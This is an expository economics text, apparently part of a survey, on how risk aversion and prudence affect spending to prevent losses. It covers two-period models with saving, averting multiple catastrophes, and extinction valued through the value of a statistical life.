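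Suppose the cut from 65% to 35% costs 20 instead of 30. Her wealth will then be 80 or 180 instead of 70 or 170. This is the same as accepting Peter's original offer, which only adds downside risk, and then receiving 10 for certain. With logarithmic utility, a sure gain of about 2.6 (the difference between the fair price of 30 and the 27.4 she was willing to pay) is enough to make up for the added downside risk, so she accepts.

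For rarer losses, the remainder can be a reduction in risk. If the payment is again 30 but cuts the chance of loss from 35% to 5%, her average wealth stays at 165, her worst outcome falls from 100 to 70, and the variance falls from 2,275 to 475. In the two-step version, the spread at low wealth raises the variance by only 52.5, and the merger at high wealth lowers it by 1,852.5. Most risk-averse people would accept, but someone with power utility refuses once γ is above about 6, because she gives so much weight to the small chance of having 70 instead of 100.

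### How prudent a person can be and still spend more

Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, looked for a limit on prudence that would settle the case Eeckhoudt and Gollier left open, in which the loss probability is below one half. They measured prudence by −v‴/v″, the proportional rate at which −v″ falls as wealth rises, which Kimball called absolute prudence. They assumed that it falls as people get richer, as it does with logarithmic and power utility. If Ann is risk-neutral and p* is below one half, they showed that Bea spends more than Ann whenever

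absolute prudence at B ≤ (1 − 2p*)/(p*·L).

The proof imagines the loss growing from nothing to L while p* and G stay fixed. Write y for its size along the way. Bea's net gain from spending more than Ann, multiplied by y, starts at zero with a slope of zero, and its second derivative is

(1 − 2p*)·(−v″) − p*·y·v‴,

where both derivatives of v are taken at wealth G − y. The first term comes from risk aversion and the second from prudence. If the first is at least as large as the second at every size of loss up to L, the net gain can't be negative when the loss reaches L. With absolute prudence falling in wealth, it is enough to check the full loss, and that gives the condition.

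The right side of the condition contains only the probability and the size of the loss, so it can be calculated without knowing Bea's preferences, unlike the earlier thresholds. Li and Dionne also interpret it statistically. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by L² gives (1 − 2p*)·L² divided by p*·L³. The numerator is the rate at which the variance changes with the probability, and the denominator is the average cube of the loss. The condition therefore allows more prudence when a cut in probability greatly reduces the variance, and less when the possible loss is large.

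For power utility, absolute prudence is (γ + 1) divided by wealth, so relative prudence, which is absolute prudence times wealth, is γ + 1. Economists often take 2 as a typical value of relative prudence, which is also its value under logarithmic utility (γ = 1). The condition then becomes p* ≤ B/(2G). For the homeowner with $98,000 or $58,000, it holds when p* is at most about 30%.

If the condition holds, Bea spends more, but she may also spend more when it doesn't hold. Li and Dionne claimed in a July 2010 draft that she spends more "if and only if" it holds, but they dropped the claim in their September revision. It was too strong because the homeowner, with logarithmic utility, spends more than a risk-neutral homeowner at any p* up to about 41%, while the condition covers only p* up to 30%.

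### Rare disasters

The right side of Li and Dionne's condition grows without limit as p* approaches zero. So for any given loss that leaves people with something, everyone in the class they study will spend more on prevention than a risk-neutral person would, once the loss is rare enough. Li and Dionne mention catastrophes and environmental losses as examples of large losses with very low probabilities, and add that risks with a probability above one half are uncommon.

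A person with power utility spends more than a risk-neutral one when the probability of disaster is below a threshold, which depends on how much the disaster would leave. The table gives this threshold, along with the lower one that Li and Dionne's condition guarantees. The probability is again the risk that remains after the risk-neutral person has chosen her spending, and the share lost is a fraction of what she would have without the disaster.

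| Share of wealth lost | Threshold, γ = 2 | Guaranteed, γ = 2 | Threshold, γ = 5 | Guaranteed, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| 40% | 38% | 25% | 27% | 17% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.25% | 0.17% |

For a loss of 10% of wealth, the threshold is still close to one half, but for a loss of 99% it is about 1% when γ is 2. Someone with that γ spends more than a risk-neutral person if she faces a 5% chance of losing 40% of her wealth, but less if she faces a 5% chance of losing 99% of it. A rarer disaster favours spending more than a risk-neutral person would, while a worse one favours spending less, because money becomes so valuable to those who have lost almost everything.

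Someone who spends less than a risk-neutral person may still spend a lot. A risk-neutral person with $100,000 who could lose $99,000 would pay up to $990 for each percentage point cut from the probability of that loss. The table shows only whether risk aversion and prudence together raise spending above what average losses alone would justify.

### Comparing two risk-averse people

Few people are risk-neutral, so it would be more useful to compare risk-averse people with one another. In 2021 Peter found a way to do this that keeps the form of Eeckhoudt and Gollier's result. Let Ann be risk-averse again, with utility function u, and let Bea's utility be v = k(u). Now measure outcomes in units of Ann's utility instead of dollars. On that scale Ann is risk-neutral, because she simply maximises the average. The function k takes the place of Bea's utility function, and an adjusted probability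 takes the place of p*:

p̂ = p*·u′(B) / [p*·u′(B) + (1 − p*)·u′(G)].

The adjustment gives the bad state extra weight because money is worth more to Ann there. Financial economists use the same adjustment to price assets. If Ann is risk-averse, p̂ is always higher than p*. If she has logarithmic utility and would have $98,000 without the loss or $58,000 with it, the adjustment raises a 15% chance of loss to 23% and a 37% chance to 50%.

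Bea is more risk-averse than Ann if k″ is negative, and the sign of k‴ now takes the place of prudence in the comparison. If Bea is more risk-averse, she spends less than Ann when k‴ is positive and p̂ is at least one half, and more when k‴ is negative and p̂ is at most one half. In the remaining cases the effects conflict, but Peter determines who spends more in some of them by limiting the size of k‴ relative to k″.

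Unlike the threshold of Jullien and colleagues, Peter's p̂ depends only on Ann's preferences and the risk she faces, so he can compare her with a class of people at once. But he has to know the sign of k‴ to do this.

With power utility, the sign of k‴ depends on how far Bea's γ exceeds Ann's. If Ann's γ is g, with g greater than 1, then k‴ is negative when Bea's γ is between g and 2g − 1, and positive when it is higher. So if p̂ is below one half, raising γ from 2 to anything up to 3, or from 3 to anything up to 5, increases spending. A larger increase in γ might not. With exponential utility, the corresponding limit is a doubling of absolute risk aversion.

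The adjusted probability p̂ can be one half even when the real probability p* is very small. With power utility, p̂ is one half when p*/(1 − p*) equals (B/G) raised to the power γ. If Ann's γ is 2 and the disaster would take 90% of her wealth, this happens when p* is about 1%. If Bea's γ is 3, k‴ is zero, so only p̂ determines whether she spends more or less than Ann. Bea spends more if Ann's spending leaves a 0.5% chance of the disaster, and less if it leaves a 2% chance.

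## Paying today against a danger that comes later

In the standard model, a person pays for protection out of the same wealth that the loss would reduce. People often pay long before the loss could happen. Menegatti and Rebessi (2010), in *On the substitution between saving and prevention*, repeat three examples from Menegatti's 2009 paper: a driver who takes a safe-driving course, a householder who buys an alarm and a smoker who gives up smoking. Each makes a sacrifice today to lower the chance of a future accident, burglary or illness. In the two-period model that Menegatti built for such cases, prudence raises spending on self-protection instead of reducing it.

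### Two periods without saving

Let w₁ be a person's income today and w₂ her income tomorrow. The loss L can happen only tomorrow, and she spends e out of today's income to make it less likely. She maximises

u(w₁ − e) + p(e)·u(w₂ − L) + (1 − p(e))·u(w₂).

At her best level of spending,

−p′(e)·[u(w₂) − u(w₂ − L)] = u′(w₁ − e).

The left side is the gain from spending another dollar, as in the one-period model. The right side is the cost, which is now her marginal utility today. In the one-period model, the cost was her average marginal utility across states, including the one in which she had both paid and suffered the loss. Here her wealth after a loss is w₂ − L whether or not she paid, so protection no longer makes her worst outcome worse.

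Suppose again that Ann is risk-neutral. She spends e*, at which −p′(e*)·L = 1, and this leaves a loss probability of p*. Menegatti adds the assumption that

w₁ − e* = w₂ − p*·L.

In other words, after Ann has paid, she has as much to consume today as she will have on average tomorrow. Without this assumption, someone who dislikes uneven consumption might spend more on protection just because she is richer today than tomorrow, or less because she is poorer. With it, the net gain to Bea, who has utility function v, from spending a dollar more than Ann is

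[v(w₂) − v(w₂ − L)]/L − v′(w₂ − p*·L).

As in the one-period comparison, the first term is Bea's average marginal utility between w₂ − L and w₂. The second is her marginal utility at a single income level, which is the midpoint of that range when p* is one half. In that case, she spends more than Ann if she is prudent, because her marginal utility is then a convex function of income and its average over the range is higher than its value at the midpoint. If p* is below one half, the single level is above the midpoint, where a risk-averse person's marginal utility is lower, so risk aversion and prudence both raise spending. If p* is above one half, the level is below the midpoint, so prudence still raises spending but risk aversion lowers it.

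This settles the case of rare losses, which Eeckhoudt and Gollier's one-period model left open. In *Prudence and Different Kinds of Prevention* (2018), Menegatti considers people who can spend both in advance and at the time of the danger. Under some conditions on the loss probability, prudence tends to raise what they spend in advance and lower what they spend at the time. A prudent shopkeeper might then spend more on an alarm this year and less on a guard next year.

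The assumption of even consumption matters a great deal. Hofmann and Peter, in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, do without it and compare people whose utility functions are more and less concave. They find that the person with the more concave function spends more on self-protection only if current consumption is large enough. To see why, let Ann be risk-averse with utility function u, and let Bea's be k(u), with k concave. If we choose the scale so that both women assign the same utilities to w₂ and w₂ − L, Bea's net gain from spending more than Ann is

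u′(w₁ − e*)·[1 − k′(u(w₁ − e*))].

This is positive when today's consumption is above a threshold between w₂ − L and w₂. A person who is poor today may refuse to pay because she can't spare the money, however much she dislikes risk.

The same applies to self-insurance. More risk-averse people always buy more of it in Dionne and Eeckhoudt's one-period model, but in a two-period model without saving they buy more only if they have more to consume today than they would after the loss.

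### What changes when people can save

Most people can also prepare for a loss by putting money aside. Peter (2017), in *Optimal self-protection in two periods*, lets people save and borrow, and finds that prudence again lowers self-protection. Let s be the amount saved, R the amount to which a saved dollar grows by tomorrow, and β the weight a person puts on tomorrow's utility. Tomorrow she has G = w₂ + R·s if no loss occurs and B = G − L if it does. She maximises

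u(w₁ − e − s) + β·[p(e)·u(B) + (1 − p(e))·u(G)].

At the best plan, a dollar spent on protection and a dollar saved both bring as much utility tomorrow as they cost today:

−p′(e)·β·[u(G) − u(B)] = u′(w₁ − e − s)

β·R·[p(e)·u′(B) + (1 − p(e))·u′(G)] = u′(w₁ − e − s).

The right sides are the same, so the left sides must be equal, and β cancels:

−p′(e)·[u(G) − u(B)] = R·[p(e)·u′(B) + (1 − p(e))·u′(G)].

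Apart from the factor R, this is Ehrlich and Becker's condition from 1972. She could have saved the dollar she spent on protection and had R dollars more tomorrow, even after a loss. Paying in advance therefore makes her poorer in the bad state after all. Peter concludes that when people use saving to spread their consumption over time, it makes no difference that they pay for protection upfront.

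Menegatti and Rebessi had already shown that saving and self-protection are substitutes, for two reasons. Both come out of today's income, so the more a person saves, the more utility she gives up by spending another dollar on protection. Losing L also lowers her utility less when she has more savings, so she gains less from making the loss less likely. Menegatti and Rebessi add that a higher interest rate leads people to spend less on self-protection if it leads them to save more.

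Prudent people save against uncertainty, and this is how saving replaces self-protection. But a more prudent person doesn't always save more than a less prudent one. Bauer and Buchholz (2008), in *How Changing Prudence and Risk Aversion Affect Optimal Saving*, find that higher prudence alone guarantees more saving only for certain combinations of the interest rate and the discount rate. For other combinations, the amount saved also depends on how differences in risk aversion shift consumption between the periods.

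If people can also buy fair insurance, whose premium tracks the loss probability, saving is no longer a substitute for self-protection. Menegatti and Rebessi show that people then save only to even out consumption, and spend on self-protection until the last dollar spent lowers tomorrow's expected loss by R dollars.

### The same offer with and without saving

In Peter's one-period example, a person with wealth of 200 could pay 30 to cut the chance of losing 100 from 65% to 35%, and every prudent person refused. Suppose instead that she has an income of 165 today and 200 tomorrow, that the loss can happen only tomorrow, and that she pays the 30 today. There is no interest, and she weights tomorrow's utility the same as today's. If she refuses, she consumes 165 today and 135 on average tomorrow; if she accepts, she consumes 135 today and 165 on average tomorrow. The gap between today's consumption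 and tomorrow's average is 30 either way, which is the all-or-nothing counterpart of Menegatti's assumption.

Any prudent person who can't save accepts. Paying costs her 30 units of consumption, valued at her average marginal utility between consumption levels of 135 and 165. The lower risk is worth as much to her as 30 units valued at her average marginal utility between 100 and 200. Both ranges are centred on 150, and because she is prudent, her average marginal utility is higher over the wider one.

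If she can save and borrow, every prudent person refuses. Instead of paying the 30 and saving s, she could refuse and save s + 30, which would leave today's consumption the same. Tomorrow she would then face a 65% chance of 130 + s and a 35% chance of 230 + s, instead of a 35% chance of 100 + s and a 65% chance of 200 + s. This is Peter's original choice with every amount raised by s + 30, and a prudent person would rather not pay. With logarithmic utility, she would refuse and save about 21. If she had to accept, she would borrow about 6.

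The table shows the most that people would pay today for this reduction in risk and for a cut from 10% to 5%. For the smaller risk, today's income is 195, so average consumption is again equally uneven between today and later whether or not a risk-neutral person pays the most she would be willing to.

| Utility function | 65% to 35%, no saving | 65% to 35%, with saving | 10% to 5%, no saving | 10% to 5%, with saving |
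|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 31.0 | 28.1 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Power, γ = 2 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Power, γ = 5 | 40.5 | 16.0 | 23.7 | 11.6 |

For the likely loss, a higher γ raises the payment if people can't save and lowers it if they can. For the rare loss, a higher γ raises the payment whether or not they can save. When γ is 5, being able to save halves what a person would pay to avoid the rare loss, but she would still pay more than twice as much as a risk-neutral person.

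### Dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption

In a model with more than one period, the curvature γ determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time. If a person with power utility will certainly have 100 dollars today and 200 tomorrow, she would give up 2^γ dollars tomorrow for one more dollar today, which is two dollars if γ is 1 and 32 dollars if γ is 5. Two people with different values of γ therefore disagree about how to spread consumption over time, even when nothing is uncertain.

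Huber (2021), in *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, objects to earlier two-period comparisons for this reason. He follows Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman, who argued in 1974 that we can compare two people's risk aversion only if they would make the same choices when outcomes are certain. Under their approach, a person with consumption c₁ today and c₂ tomorrow maximises the expected value of

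φ(u(c₁) + v(c₂)),

where φ is increasing and concave. The functions u and v determine how she likes to spread consumption over time. Making φ more concave raises her risk aversion and leaves her choices between certain outcomes unchanged.

Write U_G for her utility over both periods if no loss occurs and U_B for her utility over both periods if it does. Without saving, her best level of self-protection satisfies

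−p′(e)·[φ(U_G) − φ(U_B)] = u′(w₁ − e)·[p(e)·φ′(U_B) + (1 − p(e))·φ′(U_G)].

The right side is again an average over the good and bad states. If she pays and the loss happens anyway, she is no poorer then than if she hadn't paid, but her lifetime utility is lower because she had less to consume today. If she dislikes risk to her lifetime utility, this counts heavily against paying, so the one-period result holds again even without saving. Huber finds that more risk-averse people spend more on self-protection if and only if the loss probability is below a threshold, whether or not they can save. They always spend more on self-insurance.

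The table below shows how much it matters to separate these traits for the two offers when nobody can save. The columns headed "γ raised" come from the previous table, where a higher γ strengthens both the dislike of risk and the dislike of uneven consumption. In the other columns, only risk aversion rises, and u and v stay logarithmic.

| Relative risk aversion towards tomorrow's income | 65% to 35%, γ raised | 65% to 35%, risk aversion alone | 10% to 5%, γ raised | 10% to 5%, risk aversion alone |
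|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 30.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 40.5 | 20.9 | 23.7 | 16.6 |

For the likely loss, greater risk aversion alone lowers the payment from 31.0 to 20.9. Raising γ increases the payment to 40.5, because a person with a high γ also strongly wants to avoid having plenty today and little tomorrow, and self-protection is her only way to do anything about it. So when a two-period model has a single γ, a finding that "more risk-averse" people spend more on safety may reflect their taste for steady consumption.

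Many economists separate the two traits with recursive preferences instead. The person first converts tomorrow's gamble into the sure amount she would accept in its place, then weighs that amount against today's consumption. The first step uses one function for her attitude to risk, and the second uses another for her wish for steady consumption. Huber points out that people with such preferences can choose a plan that gives them lower lifetime utility in every state than another available plan.

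In one of Huber's simulations, people have 100 in each period and face a 30% chance of losing 50. If they can't save and have a fairly weak wish for steady consumption, their spending on self-insurance rises with risk aversion up to a coefficient of about 17 and then falls. If they can save, spending keeps rising with risk aversion. Huber proves that saving also restores the one-period result for self-protection under these preferences.

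Heinzel and Peter (2022), in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, use recursive preferences to study how people respond when their future income also becomes uncertain. People in the model can combine saving, self-protection and self-insurance, and each can displace the others. They often respond mainly by saving, and may even spend less on self-protection as their income becomes riskier. An economist who saw only that low spending might wrongly conclude that they were imprudent. More recently, Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, discusses the two-period models mainly in terms of how saving substitutes for self-protection.

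Huber considers his results good news for empirical work, because economists can apply the one-period theory without modelling when people pay. They still have to decide how long a period lasts. In his survey, Peter divides about 1.4 million burglaries in the United States in 2017 by 142 million homes, which gives a risk of just under 1% a year. Over the 15 years that an alarm typically lasts, the chance of at least one burglary is nearly 14%, if the risk is the same and independent each year. The same danger may therefore be below a probability threshold if the period is one year but above it if the period is 15 years.

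### When saving is a real alternative

Peter's 2017 result assumes that people can save and borrow freely. A household that has no savings and can't get a loan is closer to the person in Menegatti's model. The result also assumes that savings keep their value when the loss occurs. Money in a bank is still there after a burglary, but a disaster that ruins a whole economy could also wipe out much of people's savings.

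If people survive the loss and keep their savings, each saved dollar is worth most to them in the bad state. Extinction is different because nobody is left to spend the money. Suppose that the loss kills everyone, and let D be the utility a person assigns to this outcome, however much she has saved. She maximises

u(w₁ − e − s) + β·[p(e)·D + (1 − p(e))·u(G)].

Combining the conditions for saving and self-protection as before gives

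−p′(e)·[u(G) − D] = R·(1 − p(e))·u′(G).

The term p(e)·u′(B) drops out of the cost because there is no longer a state in which she has paid, suffered the loss and must live on less. Prudence weighed against self-protection because of that state, so it no longer does, even when people can save.

Saving also stops being a precaution, because a saved dollar is useful only if she survives. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes her want to save less. Saving makes survival more valuable, because survivors have more to spend, so it gives her a stronger reason to lower the risk. It does not soften the loss, but Menegatti and Rebessi's other reason why saving replaces self-protection still applies, since saving and self-protection both come out of today's income.

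The economist Charles Jones uses a two-period model with a loss of this kind to study spending on AI safety. In such a model, how much people should spend depends on the gap u(G) − D, which is how much better it is for people to survive than for everyone to die. Prudence and risk aversion describe only how utility changes with consumption, so they can't determine the size of that gap.

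## Losses that ruin everyone and losses that kill everyone

How much people should pay to avert a disaster depends partly on what a dollar would be worth to them if the disaster happened anyway. That value, multiplied by the disaster's probability, p, is the part of the cost of protection that can make a more risk-averse person spend less.

This part of the cost differs greatly between a catastrophe that takes a fixed sum and leaves people with almost nothing, one that takes a fixed share of whatever they have, and extinction. Unless the text credits a source, the figures below are new calculations from the formulas.

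### A fixed loss that leaves almost nothing

The table shows the most that someone with $100,000 and power utility would pay, out of that money, to cut the chance of a loss from 2% to 1%. The first column shows how much the loss would leave her with.

| Left after the loss | Risk-neutral | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500 | $960 | $2,630 |
| $10,000 | $900 | $3,510 | $1,590 |
| $1,000 | $990 | $500 | $160 |

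When γ is 2, her payment rises at first as the loss gets worse, then falls sharply. If the loss would leave her only $100, she would pay about $50.

To see why, let wealth in the bad state, B, shrink towards zero with γ above 1. The utility gap between the two states then grows like B^(1−γ)/(γ − 1), but the marginal utility of a dollar in the bad state grows like B^(−γ), which is faster. The ratio of the benefit of another dollar of spending to its cost is roughly

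[−p′(e)/p(e)]·B/(γ − 1),

which tends to zero with B. If γ is 2 and she would have $1,000 left, another dollar is worth spending only if it removes at least a thousandth of the remaining probability. If she would have $10 left, it must remove a tenth. (The ratio also tends to zero when γ is between 0 and 1, because the utility gap then stays finite while marginal utility does not.) So the best level of spending vanishes as the loss approaches total ruin.

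This result depends on her having to live on what the loss leaves her. Suppose instead that the loss takes everything and a relief fund then guarantees her $1,000, whatever she spent on protection. Her worst outcome is about the same as in the last row of the table, but paying for protection no longer makes it worse. When γ is 2, she would now pay $50,000 for the same cut in probability, a hundred times as much as before, and when γ is 5, she would pay almost $97,000. These sums show how much of her unwillingness to pay comes from being a dollar poorer after the loss for each dollar she spends on protection, though they are not a guide to behaviour.

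### A loss that takes a share of consumption

A war or an economic collapse is more likely to destroy a share of what people consume than a fixed amount. If φ now stands for that share, consumption after the disaster is (1 − φ)(w − e), so a dollar spent on protection lowers it by only 1 − φ dollars, or ten cents if the disaster destroys 90%.

That is enough to stop spending from vanishing. As φ approaches 1, the ratio of benefit to cost tends to

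[−p′(e)/p(e)]·(w − e)/(γ − 1),

which no longer contains the little that is left. In this limit, spending another 1% of consumption is worthwhile if it removes more than γ − 1 percent of the remaining probability.

Power utility also gives an exact formula for willingness to pay. Write A = (1 − φ)^(1−γ). Expected utility is then proportional to (w − e)^(1−γ)·[1 + p(A − 1)], and the share of income worth paying to cut the probability from p₀ to p₁ is

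1 − {[1 + p₁(A − 1)] / [1 + p₀(A − 1)]}^(1/(γ−1)).

For a cut from 2% to 1%, this gives the following shares.

| Share lost | γ = 0 | γ = 2 | γ = 3.5 | γ = 6 | γ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 7.6% | 20% | 13% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 33% | 24% | 13% | 6.7% |

For a loss of 90%, willingness to pay peaks at about 20% of income when γ is near 3.5. It falls after that, but is still about seven times the risk-neutral figure when γ is 11. The decline comes from the term for paying and suffering the loss anyway, which is smaller here but not zero.

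On the right of the table, the rows for 90% and 99% are nearly the same. When A is very large, the formula reduces to 1 − (p₁/p₀)^(1/(γ−1)), which doesn't depend on the size of the loss. A person with a high γ regards losing 99% as far worse than losing 90%, but she would pay no more to halve the chance of it. The greater harm of the larger loss is offset by the much higher value she would place on the money she had left.

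Whether a loss is a fixed sum or a share of wealth can matter more than γ does. A person with $100,000 and a γ of 2 would pay $3,510 to halve a 2% risk of losing $90,000, but $7,630 to halve a 2% risk of losing 90% of their wealth. The same person would pay $500 if the possible loss were $99,000, and about $33,000 if it were 99%.

### Several catastrophes at once

Societies face more than one such danger, and how much it is worth paying to avert one depends on the others. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) model disasters that occur at random, possibly more than once, at a constant average rate. Each disaster permanently removes a random share of consumption. Martin and Pindyck measure both the benefit and the cost of averting a disaster as a share of consumption given up forever.

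In their simplest example, γ is 2 and two disasters, each of which would halve consumption, are certain to happen at a future date unless society averts them. If only one threatened, society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert it. When both threaten, averting either one alone is worth 40%, because the other will make people poorer and so make their remaining consumption more valuable. Averting both is worth 60%, less than the two separate values combined (80%). If averting each costs 35%, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet society does best to choose just one, because after paying for the first it would give up only 33% of its remaining consumption for the second.

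The general rule measures the benefit of averting a disaster, and the cost of doing so, as shares of consumption. It then converts each share s to (1 − s)^(1 − γ) − 1. On this scale, the benefits of several projects add up and the costs compound, as successive taxes do. Society should choose the set of projects that maximizes one plus the sum of the benefits, divided by the product of one plus each cost.

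Choosing the best project first and then the next best can lead to the wrong set of projects. Martin and Pindyck give an example, again with γ equal to 2, in which averting one disaster is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting each of two others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better than averting the first alone, but averting only the two smaller ones is better still.

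They also prove that if γ is high enough, society should avert exactly one disaster, no matter how many would each pass a cost-benefit test for being averted on their own. A more risk-averse society may therefore take on fewer projects, because each one leaves less consumption to pay for the others.

To illustrate the method, they assign rough numbers to seven catastrophes. The last two columns show what averting each would be worth if the other six remain.

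| Catastrophe | Average number per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Worth, γ = 2 | Worth, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
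| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Although every project is worth more than it costs at both values of γ, society should leave out climate and earthquakes when γ is 2. When γ is 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. The climate catastrophe is included at the higher γ because it is rare but severe, and a higher γ gives more weight to severe losses. Averting all seven catastrophes is worth 34% of consumption when γ is 2 and 44% when it is 4, less than the sums of their separate values, which are 46% and 91%.

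Martin and Pindyck call these estimates speculative. They had plenty of data on floods, storms and earthquakes, but the figures for terrorism rest on a few authors' subjective judgements.

Their model also covers policies that make a disaster rarer without ruling it out. By their formula, halving the rate of mega-viruses is worth about 8.6% of consumption when γ is 2 and 21% when it is 4, in both cases more than half the value of eliminating the threat. In the one-period model, halving the risk is worth less than half as much as eliminating it for any γ above 2. When γ is 4, cutting the chance of losing 90% of consumption from 2% to 1% is worth 19% of consumption, while cutting it to zero is worth 64%.

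The two models differ because disasters in the first can recur, and later ones strike people already impoverished by earlier ones. The initial reductions in the disaster rate are worth the most because they prevent the worst accumulations of losses. The one-period figures are the better guide for a danger that could strike only once.

The repeated model also fails when γ is high and losses can be nearly total, because expected utility is then not finite. With the distribution of losses that Martin and Pindyck chose for climate, expected utility is finite only if γ is below 5.

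### Turning deaths into lost consumption

Some of the seven catastrophes would kill people as well as make them poorer. Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into lost consumption with the value of a statistical life, which is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by one in 10,000, the value is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death.

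Estimates of the value of a statistical life range from three to ten times a person's lifetime consumption. At six times, Martin and Pindyck find that a given chance of death is as bad as losing at least five times that percentage of consumption, so a virus that killed 4% of the population would count as a fall in consumption of at least 20%. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that the multiple is large because everyone loses only a marginal amount of utility when consumption falls, whereas the people who die lose all of theirs. A later paper, *Welfare costs of catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020), estimates that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

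Converting deaths into a monetary loss gives them the right weight if the value of a statistical life is right. But people made poorer by a disaster would badly miss the money they had spent trying to prevent it, while people killed by it would not. To capture this difference, economists need a separate utility function for the state in which the disaster happens.

### Losses that money cannot make good

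State-dependent utility depends on which state of the world occurs as well as on wealth. Cook and Graham (1977) use it in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* to study irreplaceable goods such as family snapshots, good health or the life of a child. A person has one utility function for wealth while she has the good and a lower one after losing it.

They define two prices for such a good. The ransom is the most a person would pay to keep it when she would otherwise certainly lose it. The compensation is the least she would accept for giving it up. The two are equal for something she can replace in a shop, but in general they differ.

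For instance, her utility might be the logarithm of her wealth while she has the good and the logarithm of half her wealth after she has lost it. If her wealth is $100,000, her ransom is $50,000 and her compensation is $100,000. Cook and Graham show that if people can insure at fair prices and would pay a larger ransom when richer, the right value for small cuts in the probability of loss lies between the ransom and the compensation. Here it is about $69,300, so a cut of one percentage point is worth about $693.

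People in this position buy less than full insurance, because insurance moves money to a state in which it may be no more useful. In the logarithmic example, an extra dollar adds the same utility in both states, so she buys no insurance at all. Cook and Graham observe that, for the same reason, a household would not want life insurance on a dependent child. The household might still pay a great deal to keep the child safe.

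This weakens the case against self-protection. Bea is more risk-averse than Ann, and her extra reluctance to pay comes from the bad state, where it is multiplied by the value a dollar has to Ann in that state. The less useful money is after the loss, the smaller this product becomes and the higher the probability threshold rises. If money were useless after the loss, the threshold would disappear.

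Extinction is an extreme case of an irreplaceable loss. No sum would compensate for it, so Cook and Graham's upper bound is infinite. Their result also assumes a large group of insurers whose total wealth is the same in every state, but nobody could insure against extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

Protection can be worth more when insurance is unavailable. Cook and Graham repeat an example by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a community has one $10,000 fire a year and no fire insurance. The community gains from hiring a fire engine that prevents the fire, even if the engine costs $12,000 a year. If the community could form an insurance pool, the engine would be worth only $10,000 a year.

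### Extinction when payment costs the dead nothing

Suppose that people pay e out of the consumption they would enjoy if they survived, and that extinction has utility D whatever they paid. They maximise

p(e)·D + (1 − p(e))·u(w − e).

This has the same form as the model of the lawyer's fee, which Liqun Liu, Andrew Rettenmaier and Thomas Saving published in 2009. The relief fund in the first example worked in the same way. At the best level of spending,

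−p′(e)·[u(G) − D] = (1 − p(e))·u′(G),

where G is consumption if people survive. Dividing the utility gap u(G) − D by the right side gives the value of a statistical life, and people should spend until the last dollar cuts the probability by one divided by that value.

Again, k is the concave function that turns Ann's utility into Bea's, on the scale where the two women agree on the utility of extinction and on the utility of surviving with G. As with the lawyer's fee, only the positive term of Bea's net gain is left, so she spends more than Ann at every probability. Bea's value of a statistical life is Ann's divided by k′(u(G)). Because k′(u(G)) is below 1, Bea's value is higher.

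A higher probability of death makes people more willing to pay to reduce the risk, whereas a higher probability of ruin makes them more reluctant, because they are more likely to need the money afterwards. John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser pointed out in 1996 that people who are likely to die will probably not miss the money, and called this the dead-anyway effect. It appears in the formula as the factor 1 − p(e). Raising the risk of death from 2% to 50%, with G unchanged, nearly doubles the value of a statistical life.

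For ordinary deaths, Louis Eeckhoudt and James Hammitt showed in 2004 that the effect of risk aversion is ambiguous if people care about what they leave their heirs. Money then has some value after death, which brings back the bad-state term. Extinction leaves no heirs, so the simple result fits extinction better than one person's death.

"More risk-averse" is harder to define when one of the outcomes is extinction. Bea is sure to spend more than Ann only if her utility is a concave transformation of Ann's over death as well as money. Raising γ in a power utility function doesn't guarantee this, because γ describes only how utility changes with consumption. If we take the value of a statistical life from data, that already fixes the utility gap between life and death, so changing γ has little further effect on spending to prevent extinction.

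The table shows the share of income or lifetime consumption worth paying to cut a one-off risk of each of the three catastrophes from 2% to 1%. For extinction, the value of a statistical life is six times lifetime consumption at every γ.

| γ | Fixed loss that leaves 10% | Loss of 90% of consumption | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
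| 3.5 | 2.4% | 20% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 13% | 5.2% |
| 11 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.6% |

The payment to avoid extinction falls slightly as γ rises, because a higher γ makes large payments more painful.

In the table, a person with a γ of 3.5 would pay nearly four times as much to halve the chance of losing 90% of her consumption as to halve the chance of extinction. She would therefore rather die than live on less than about a third of what she now consumes, or less than a seventh if γ is 2. Few people who have become poor behave as if this were true, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for losses of this size.

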